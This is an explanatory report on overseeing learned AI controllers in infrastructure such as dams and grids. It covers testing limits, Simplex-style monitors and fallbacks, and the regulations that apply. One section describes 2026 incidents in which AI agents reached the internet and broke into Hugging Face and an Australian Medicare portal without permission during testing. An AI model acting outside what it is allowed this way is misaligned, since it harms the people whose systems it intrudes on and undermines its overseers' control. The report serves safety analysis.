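|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The final collapse of the Iberian grid in 2025 | An automatic system |
| Up to about 30 minutes | The faults on the xylene column | An automatic system, unless staff have shown in realistic drills that they can respond in time |
| Half an hour to several hours | The reservoir in the example storm | A person, with an automatic system in reserve |
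| Days or longer | A study of a new grid connection | A person, who can also consult others |

The boundaries are approximate. A person may be able to handle a familiar fault with one clear alarm even when only five minutes remain, but could take hours to understand an unfamiliar one. An operator should also move a task up the table if the supervisor watches many machines or rarely practises.

At the reservoir, staff and an automatic protective function can share the work by using different trip points. Staff would start investigating at 99.5 m and have three hours before the water reached 101.0 m. If nobody had acted or cancelled the automatic response by then, the protective function would sound the sirens and then open the gates. If it needed no time to notice or decide, and the sirens warned people as quickly as staff could, its response would take 90 minutes and the water would stop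 25 cm below the crest.

Sharma and Pursiainen want a machine to wait for explicit approval when an error could do major harm, and releasing water by mistake could kill someone. Waiting makes sense while opening the gates can still prevent overtopping. After that, an unanswered request has the same effect as deciding to let the dam overtop. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what the machine should do if nobody answers, even where the law requires human oversight. The protective function should also compare readings from more than one gauge before it opens the gates, since one bad sensor was enough to set off MCAS.

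## Can a learned controller be held to these limits?

Engineers can estimate how often a gate motor will seize because many similar motors have seized before. A learned controller has no comparable record, so the operator of a real reservoir could not look up the failure rate that the example assumes.

The standard way to calculate risk starts by listing the ways a system can fail and giving each a probability. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that this suits AI poorly, because nobody can list all the failures in advance and an AI system can fail without its output looking wrong. They are writing about general-purpose systems such as language models. A flood-gate controller is simpler. It can only open the gates, close them or leave them alone, so engineers can list the harm each action could do, but they still can't say how often the controller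 will choose the wrong one.

Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation that gives a range instead of a single probability and records the assumptions behind it. For the reservoir, a range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 dangerous storms would put the limit for the protective function between 1 failure in 300 demands and 1 in 1,500. But the range needs a basis, and the obvious one is testing.

### How many storms would prove it?

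If the controller fails in 1 dangerous storm out of 100, it has a 0.99 chance of getting through any one of them. To claim with 95% confidence that it does better than that, the operator needs a run of n independent, failure-free storms so long that a 1-in-100 controller would have had less than a 5% chance of producing it:

0.99^n < 0.05, which requires n = 299

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free storms needed | Time at one dangerous storm in 10 years |
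|---|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 2 | 5 | 50 years |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 10 | 29 | 290 years |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | About 3,000 years |
| Fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 30,000 years |

A single failure would raise the figure in the third row to about 470 storms. Thirty years of service would include about three dangerous storms. If the controller handled all three, the operator could claim only that it fails in fewer than 63% of dangerous storms.

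A hundred dams with the same controller would see ten such storms a year between them and reach 300 in 30 years. That would be useful evidence, but one weather system can fill several reservoirs at once, so the storms wouldn't all be independent. A controller that works in a broad valley may fail in a steep one, and the vendor would have to leave the software unchanged for all 30 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot practically confirm the very low failure rates required of flight software. To demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a common target for systems that keep an airliner in the air, one computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli also considered installing several separately written programs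 and multiplying their failure probabilities. That calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do would take an equally impossible amount of testing. Adding a second learned controller as a backup raises the same problem, since two controllers trained on the same storm records could easily respond wrongly to the same storm.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that someone who has watched a program run for ten years without failure, and knows almost nothing else about it, should give only about even odds that it will run for another ten without failing. They accepted that other evidence, such as a careful design process, can raise confidence somewhat, but not to the very high levels that some systems require.

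Both arguments apply to ordinary software too, but an engineer can read a short program and may be able to prove that it opens the gates whenever the water passes a set level. Researchers can prove some properties of small neural networks, though this gets much harder as the network grows.

### Unfamiliar storms and drift

The calculation also assumes that the test storms resemble future storms. A learned controller's errors tend to cluster in conditions its training data didn't cover, so the mix of storms in a test can matter more than the number. A controller might handle every familiar storm but fail in half of the unfamiliar ones. If one dangerous storm in five is unfamiliar, the controller will fail in about 1 in 10 dangerous storms. But if only one of the 300 test storms is unfamiliar, the controller has a 50% chance of a perfect score, which would lead the operator to claim a failure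 rate below 1 in 100.

*Drift* is a change in the controller or its surroundings that makes earlier test results out of date. For example, silt can build up in the reservoir, so the same inflow raises the water faster, or a contractor can install a new gauge that reads slightly differently. The vendor can also cause drift by retraining the controller on recent data, which may improve its performance on ordinary days but also change how it responds to a flood.

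When failures are rare, drift is hard to notice. If the failure rate starts at 1 in 100 and doubles every five years, it reaches 1 in 10 after about 17 years. On average, fewer than two dangerous storms would arrive in that time, and the controller would have only about a 6% chance of failing in any of them.

Staff can look for drift in ordinary weather instead. If the controller predicts the water level an hour ahead, they can compare each prediction with the gauge reading. The statistical tests that detect a sudden failure will also detect steadily growing errors. But accurate predictions on ordinary days don't show how the controller would behave in an extreme storm.

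The operator can remove one source of drift by not letting the controller learn while in service. The operator can also treat every new version as a new controller with no track record, but this requires knowing when the version changes. Thapa and colleagues point out that research on AI security often assumes a transparent model and a controlled test, whereas infrastructure operators have to keep their systems running continuously and may depend on a vendor's model that they can't inspect.

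### What simulation adds

A computer could simulate 30,000 storms, enough to claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000. But that claim would apply to the real reservoir only if the simulated storms have the right mix and the model of the valley and gates stays accurate in floods larger than any on record. The simulation also has to include the stuck gauges and power cuts that come with a real storm.

An operator can put a number on this doubt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator leaves out something that would make the controller fail in half of all real storms. Even if the controller never fails in simulation, the operator should expect it to fail in 1 in 40 real storms (0.05 × 0.5). More simulation runs can't lower that figure, but better evidence about the simulator can, such as a comparison of its predictions with past floods that the engineers didn't use to build it.

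Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving there are none. A search program can vary the timing of the rain, the gauge errors and the jammed gates until the controller fails. If the storm it finds is physically possible, the engineers have a defect to fix, even if such storms are rare. Each time the vendor retrains the controller, the engineers can also replay every storm that has caused a failure.

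### No safety credit for the learned controller

No realistic amount of testing can establish a dependable failure rate for the controller, so the main engineering answer is to assume that it fails in every dangerous storm instead of 1 in 10. This makes the most exposed resident's calculated risk without protection ten times as high, at 0.03 a year. The protection may then fail at most once in 3,000 demands instead of once in 300, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. But a protective function that fails once in 300 demands would still meet the target if staff with their own gauge and alarm stopped nine out of ten of the cases it missed.

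The controller can also create danger in harmless weather, so assuming that it fails in every dangerous storm does not cover the worst case. If it mistakenly shut the gates in ordinary rain once a year, and the water then rose towards the crest, the protection would be needed 1.1 times a year instead of 0.1, and the resident's risk would be 11 times as high. This kind of error is frequent enough to measure. Three years without one would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one a year. Thirty years without one would lower that limit to one in ten years, and ten similar dams could collect that much experience in three years.

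The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the equipment, a simple one stands by, and a monitor switches control between them. Engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller, so the complex one may be a neural network that nobody fully understands. At the reservoir, the simple controller could be a fixed table of gate openings, and the monitor a short program that compares the water level with a threshold. The monitor would also need to limit how far and how fast the gates may open, because the water level alone would not show that the complex controller was releasing enough water to flood the town.

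### Where to set the switching threshold

The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still keep the water below the crest, and it can't count on the learned controller to behave well until then. Imagine that the controller is holding the water steady at 101.5 m in the example storm. A monitor that projected the current trend would find no danger. If the controller then shut the gates, the water would reach the crest in an hour, but warning the town and moving the gates takes an hour and a half. The formula for the latest trip point therefore needs two changes, the worst rate of rise the controller could cause and an allowance for the time between checks:

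latest switching level = crest − worst rate of rise × (time between checks + fallback's response time) − margin for error

If the monitor checks the level every 15 minutes, the level rises by at most 0.5 m an hour and the fallback takes 90 minutes, the threshold without a margin is 102.0 − 0.5 × 1.75, or about 101.1 m.

Such a threshold will cause needless interventions, because the monitor takes over at 101.1 m even from a controller that is doing well. The operator can reduce these interventions by restricting what the controller can command. If a mechanical stop kept the gates partly open in high water and halved the worst rate of rise, the operator could raise the threshold to about 101.6 m. Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for limiting an AI system's authority and connections so that a failure can do less damage.

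The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. If it handed the gates back as soon as the water fell below 101.1 m, control could switch back and forth, moving the gates each time. Engineers usually prevent this by setting the level for returning control below the level for taking it. After an unexplained switch, a person should find the cause before the learned controller is used again. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, likewise argues that restarting a system doesn't show that anyone has understood or contained the fault.

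### When the fallback is slow or out of practice

The longer the fallback takes, the earlier the switch to it must happen. The staff takeover times below are invented, and every row includes the 90 minutes for warning the town and moving the gates.

| Fallback | Response time | Latest switching level |
|---|---|---|
| A program with a fixed table of gate openings | 1 h 30 min | 101.1 m |
| Practised staff, who take over in 30 minutes | 2 h | 100.9 m |
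| Staff who have not worked the gates for years and need 2 hours to take over | 3 h 30 min | 100.1 m |
| Staff who first have to travel to the dam and need 3 h 30 min to take over | 5 h | 99.4 m |

The last threshold is below the reservoir's normal maximum level of 99.5 m, so an operator with no other fallback would have to stop using the learned controller to run the gates before the storm arrived.

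Lost practice appears in the table as a delay, but staff who are out of practice may also give the wrong order, and switching earlier only partly makes up for that. According to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021), control-room staff will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. As their skill at manual control fades, the operator has to lower the threshold for removing the learned controller.

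Eurasia Review recommends measuring how long it takes to withdraw an AI system's authority and reach a safe mode. The withdrawal must also cancel commands still in the queue. Otherwise, if the learned controller ordered the gates shut just before the switch to the fallback, that order could undo the fallback's first correction.

An automatic fallback can also become outdated. If engineers rebuilt a gate and forgot to revise the table of openings, the fallback would release the wrong amount of water the first time anyone needed it. The low-water trials that keep staff in practice could reveal the error if they included the automatic fallback.

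### Learned control of grid emergencies

Some grid emergencies happen too fast for a person to act, so researchers have tried training controllers for them. In *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Qiuhua Huang, Renke Huang and colleagues trained controllers by trial and error on simulated grids. One applied an electrical brake to generators after a fault, and another disconnected customers when the voltage stayed too low. The researchers reported strong, robust performance on two standard test grids, the larger with 39 connection points. Members of the team later applied a faster training method to a test grid with 300 connection points.

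A learned controller might cut power to fewer customers than fixed load-shedding rules would. Engineers usually design fixed rules around a worst case or a few typical cases, so the rules can disconnect more people than a particular fault requires.

Thanh Long Vu and colleagues added a safety penalty to a controller's training in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021). The controller's score fell without limit as the grid approached the edge of its safe range. In simulations of a 39-bus grid, the controller learned to avoid that edge and coped with faults that were absent from its training. This is encouraging, but the penalty can't block a bad command in service, and the new faults were also simulated. On this evidence, a utility could reasonably let a learned controller act first and keep its conventional low-voltage relays as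 backup. The utility would then rely on the relays for safety and judge the learned controller by whether it disconnected fewer customers.

Amol Damare, Shouvik Roy and colleagues tested a learned controller with a verified fallback in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022). A neural network controlled a simulated microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own, while a conventional controller stood by. The researchers proved that the conventional controller would keep the microgrid safe if it took over anywhere within a certain range of conditions, and they derived the rule for when to switch from that proof. The microgrid stayed safe even when they attacked the neural network, and they judged the rule not overly cautious. Their proof depends on a mathematical model of the microgrid, which could be wrong in the same way as a simulator. But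 checking that model is much less work than predicting what a neural network will do in every emergency.

A monitor can also check the neural network's inputs and raise an alarm when they look unlike its training data. Joris Guérin and colleagues tested such monitors on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2023). They found that a monitor's very good scores at recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, because the network can make mistakes on familiar inputs and still handle unfamiliar ones correctly. At the dam, an unfamiliar inflow pattern would be a good reason to call in staff early, but the monitor should still use the water level to decide when to switch.

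### Functional safety standards for AI

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to a dangerous condition. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, says very little about AI, but it advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, sorts uses of AI by their connection to a safety function. They range from AI that makes decisions within the function to AI that engineers have separated so thoroughly that it can't affect the function. The reservoir's learned controller falls between these extremes because it is outside the protective function, but its failures determine how often that function has to act.

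The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under existing safety standards. For the second, they have to supplement those standards with additional methods, which they can identify. For the third, nobody has identified sufficient methods. A large neural network whose decisions nobody can explain could easily fall into the third class, which is another reason to keep it out of the protective function.

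TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a technical specification from it, TS 22440, which was still a draft in 2025 and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A specification can set requirements, though it has less standing than a full international standard. A supplier who follows TR 5469 will have a safety case organised in a recognised way, but the operator still won't have a failure rate for the controller.

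### How long detection and containment took in 2026

In three incidents in 2026, AI agents acted on outside systems without permission during testing or training. The incidents provide figures for how long organisations took to notice and stop the agents. None of the agents controlled infrastructure, so the incidents are evidence about delay but not about how often a learned controller fails.

The first incident was the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The second involved test runs at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its dates come from AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August. The third involved a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs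 it from documents tabled in parliament, using Australian time.

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Contained | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July at the latest; by OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI's first measures, 20 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July; by OpenAI, 21 July |
| AISI test runs | 25–28 July | Morning of 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | 4 August |
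| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Portal offline, 15 September | To the agency, 10 September; to the public, 24 September |

AISI took an hour to stop its runs, but the first unauthorised action had come about three days earlier. It discovered the problem afterwards through its general security monitoring, and had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. It is now adding one. AISI also admits it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

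Thapa and colleagues propose the time from detection to containment as one criterion for judging AI in infrastructure. By that measure, AISI took an hour, OpenAI took about a day in the Hugging Face case, and the two organisations in the Medicare case took 34 days between them. The measure leaves out the three, eight and up to 54 days that passed before AISI or OpenAI detected anything. The dam's operator could therefore score well on it even if nobody noticed a failure until the water was near the crest.

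Detecting a problem didn't always lead to action. An OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected system offline the same day. It resumed this type of test on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the intrusion, which began in a different way. But a faster detector wouldn't have helped on 27 June, because staff already had an alert and chose to continue.

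In the Medicare case, OpenAI found the access only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review earlier activity, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's systems hadn't detected it either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why. OpenAI then took 29 days after recording the breach internally to email the agency. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on the fifth day, after confirming the weakness.

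The weakness remained open for 88 days between the access and the shutdown. OpenAI found no sign of continuing access, so the agent was probably active for only a small part of that time. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the handling of the response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

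A water-level monitor has a much easier job than OpenAI's reviewers, who had to search billions of runs, but reporting a fault could take just as long. If a vendor found a serious fault in the reservoir's controller and took 29 days to tell the operator, the chance of a dangerous storm in the meantime would be about 0.8%. An operator who had relied on the controller to handle nine storms out of ten would unknowingly face up to ten times the calculated risk during those weeks. An operator who had given the controller no safety credit would already have allowed for its failure.

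## What do current rules require of AI in infrastructure, and do they give numbers?

Since 2024, lawmakers, cyber security agencies and AI companies have written several sets of requirements that could apply to AI in infrastructure. A few contain numbers, but these are mostly deadlines for reporting harm, or the size a disaster must reach before a rule applies. The staff at the reservoir could not use any of them to decide when to take over control of the gates from the learned controller.

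### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as *high-risk*. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Most of the requirements apply to the *provider*, the company that develops the system, and some apply to the organisation that uses it.

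The duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.

The Act requires the provider to reduce risk until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no figure, so one provider could accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death and another only 1 in a million. Because the total must also be acceptable, a provider can't allow each hazard the full amount of risk it accepts for the whole system.

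The people who oversee a high-risk system must also be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. At the reservoir, halting the controller with the gates shut would let the water keep rising until a fallback opened them. The Act sets no time limit for reaching a safe state.

The Act's fixed deadlines are for reporting. As adopted in 2024, it requires a provider to tell the authorities about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious incidents. In the example storm, the dam would overtop five hours after the trip point, so the report could arrive almost two days after the flood. The report might still prevent a second accident if other dams use the same controller.

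#### Would the reservoir's controller count as high-risk?

The amending law narrows the definition of a safety component. The provider must intend the system to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a system meant only for automation or better performance doesn't qualify. A vendor could describe the same gate software as flood protection or as efficient water management, and only the first description would clearly bring it under the Act's duties. Software for a dam built only to hold back floods might still fall outside them, because flood protection isn't on the Act's list.

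The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows where officials would draw the line:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Links live water levels to the management of locks, for road traffic | Yes | It detects situations that could directly harm people or property |
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
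| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other equipment handles the core safety functions |
| Warns grid staff of likely outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example over 15 minutes | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast could affect the grid's stability, but it does not class the forecasting system as high-risk. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the draft conditions a narrow gateway to the high-risk class.

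A separate protective function at the dam is good engineering, but under the reasoning about demand forecasts, it might help a vendor argue that the learned controller has no safety function of its own. The protection would still have to work whenever the controller failed in a dangerous storm.

### What nine cyber agencies recommend

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance for operators. *Operational technology* means equipment that monitors or controls physical processes.

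The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They also want operators to choose thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs are no longer good or safe enough. They don't suggest values for these thresholds. The only performance figures are in a fictional example about maintaining a generator, where the AI should predict failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%.

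The agencies give "latency limitations" as one reason for keeping a human in the loop. They explain elsewhere that AI may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing, but a person is usually even slower. They also warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice. The advice makes sense if conventional automation continues to handle the fast jobs and AI advises people on the slow ones, but the agencies don't say this explicitly.

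They also expect that experienced operators may move from fixed safety thresholds towards software that detects anomalies. This software could reveal a failing controller early, but the reservoir's fallback should still take over at a fixed water level.

CISA and its partners want vendors to disclose any sign that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, even if nobody has been hurt. This would cover cases that the EU's reporting deadlines miss, since those deadlines start only once an incident has caused harm. But the advice sets no deadline for disclosure, so a vendor could wait 29 days without going against its wording.

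### A bright line for generative AI

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing published by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body, gives a simpler test. It draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer of NERC, and on discussions among equipment suppliers. The briefing is not binding and is not an official ISA position.

Roxey and the suppliers propose a "bright line" that would bar generative AI from acting on its own in the most critical control systems, such as safety systems at nuclear plants and grid controls whose failure could cause a cascading blackout. Generative AI could advise in those systems, but a person would decide. Other kinds of machine learning could act autonomously, even as part of an advanced safety system.

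Their reason is that generative AI can give different answers to the same input, while other machine learning can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Determinism makes a system easier to test, but it doesn't make the output right. A deterministic gate controller that responds wrongly to an unfamiliar storm will respond the same way whenever it gets the same inputs. If it keeps learning in service, its response to those inputs can also change. The distinction would therefore allow the reservoir's controller to be used without anyone having shown how often it fails.

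In one of the briefing's fictional cases, a grid operator follows an AI assistant's advice on how much power a charging station may draw. The advice relies on a machine-learning forecast that is wrong, and the station overloads its connection to the grid. A person made the final decision, and the faulty forecast came from the kind of component the proposal would allow to act alone.

Regulators could still use the proposed ban as a minimum, since it is easy to check and needs no estimate of risk. But *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* notes that most of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors in the United States have no regulator that could enforce it. Where a regulator exists, its rules usually bind infrastructure owners, not equipment suppliers.

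### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models. A utility might use one to advise its staff, but attackers might also use one to break into the utility. Several developers have published policies that require extra safeguards once a model passes a *capability threshold*, such as being able to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. These policies are mostly voluntary and bind only the companies that adopt them.

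A *risk threshold* instead limits how likely a given harm may be, as HSE's limits do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it is better in principle to limit risk, because the danger from a capable model also depends on who can use it and how well its targets defend themselves. Risk limits would also let a company compare unlike dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, on one scale. If the company has to choose the limit before it sees the risk estimate, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

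But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk estimates should also inform decisions, but not determine them.

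This is a reasonable compromise for a general-purpose model. A utility needs it less, because its engineers can estimate the yearly risk even if they assume that a learned controller does nothing to reduce it.

#### Numbers for cyber risk

Two years later, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, found that developers' cyber thresholds still generally lacked probabilities. Many relied on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". The few numbers they found measure different things:

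| Developer | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | At least 10 times | Fall in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure |
| Meta | A month or more | Time a team of human experts would need to find the flaws that a model finds |
| OpenAI, in an early version it later changed | More than 2 times | Gain in an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks |
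| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Size of a catastrophic misuse event |

None of these gives the probability of an attack. Many frameworks also compare a new AI model with earlier ones, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can gradually make a rising risk look normal.

They propose estimating the risk with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Suppose an attack on a utility succeeds 1 time in 100 with ordinary malware and 1 time in 10 with expert malware (all these figures are invented). If there is a 20% chance that a model gives the attacker expert malware, the overall chance of success is:

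0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.028, or about 3 in 100

If new tests raise that 20% to 60%, the same calculation gives 0.064, or about 6 in 100. The method improves on the word "meaningful" by making each assumption visible and easy to revise. The result is only as reliable as its inputs, many of which would have to come from expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues use AI-assisted phishing as a case study and don't propose a single threshold.

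#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, engaging in serious criminal conduct or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

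HSE's criterion for industrial accidents also starts at 50 people, but it sets a maximum yearly frequency, which SB 53 does not. SB 53's figures determine which dangers a developer must consider, and the largest developers then choose and publish their own capability thresholds.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that these incidents include loss of control. They also advise giving AI in critical infrastructure only the permissions it needs. That could limit the damage a model can do, but a utility's staff couldn't use the law's reporting deadlines to decide when to disconnect it.

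### Why a utility still has to work out its own trip point

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When | Level of harm | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI | From 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | No figure | 2 to 15 days to report an incident |
| Nine agencies' guidance | Nobody | Published December 2025 | None | None |
| ISA briefing | Nobody | Published April 2025 | None | None |
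| Developers' frameworks | The companies that adopt them | Varies by company | A few figures, without probabilities | None for intervention |
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, without a probability | 24 hours or 15 days to report an incident |

A general law on AI can't supply the numbers behind a trip point, because they depend on the site. At a dam, for example, they depend on the level of the crest, the strength of the storm and the time needed to warn the town.

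General wording can even lead operators to intervene too late. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. According to Jackson and colleagues, the framework suggests that risks may be intolerable if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. In the example storm, overtopping is certainly imminent at 101.5 m, but by then the water has passed the point of no return. NIST recommends that organisations define their own risk tolerances, but Koessler and colleagues find little guidance in the framework on how to do so.

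Utilities work under some numerical limits, but these come from older rules about the equipment or the hazard. The 30-minute limit on the North American grid, for example, applies to the flow on the lines, regardless of what software helped produce it.

### Should the law fix the numbers?

The best argument for leaving numbers to operators is that the right time limit changes from place to place. Suppose a law gave every dam operator three hours after the trip point to start a correction. That would be exactly enough in the example storm. If the water rose 1 m an hour, the dam would overtop after two and a half hours, while the operator was still complying with the law. A limit short enough for every storm and every dam would cause needless releases at most dams.

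Lawmakers would also struggle to choose a level of risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the acceptable frequency ranged from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Two governments could therefore both follow precedent and set limits that differ by a factor of 100,000. A government could also decline to set a figure, as Britain has in its draft standard for self-driving vehicles.

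But an operator that sets its own limit saves money by choosing a lenient one, and the people below the dam bear the consequences. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar objection to AI companies setting their own tolerances. If the rule is vague, someone still has to decide what is acceptable. At Wivenhoe, judges spent years working out what the dam's manual had required of its engineers. If a learned controller failed and a flood followed, a court might similarly have to decide what "judged to be acceptable" had meant.

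The case for a legal number is much stronger for the yearly risk than for the trip point. A limit of 1 in 100,000 means the same to a resident below any dam, however fast the water rises. The law can set that limit and let engineers choose the water level for the trip point, provided they must show their calculation to someone who can reject it. Where a common time limit is useful, the law can set a maximum and require a shorter one for faster hazards, as the grid's rules already do.

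This would need regulators who can check the work. Koessler and colleagues warn that a regulator may have to make its own estimates, because companies have reasons to estimate low. That would be very hard for a frontier model, but a dam inspector could check the gauge records, time a warning drill and ask how the operator chose its worst-case storm.
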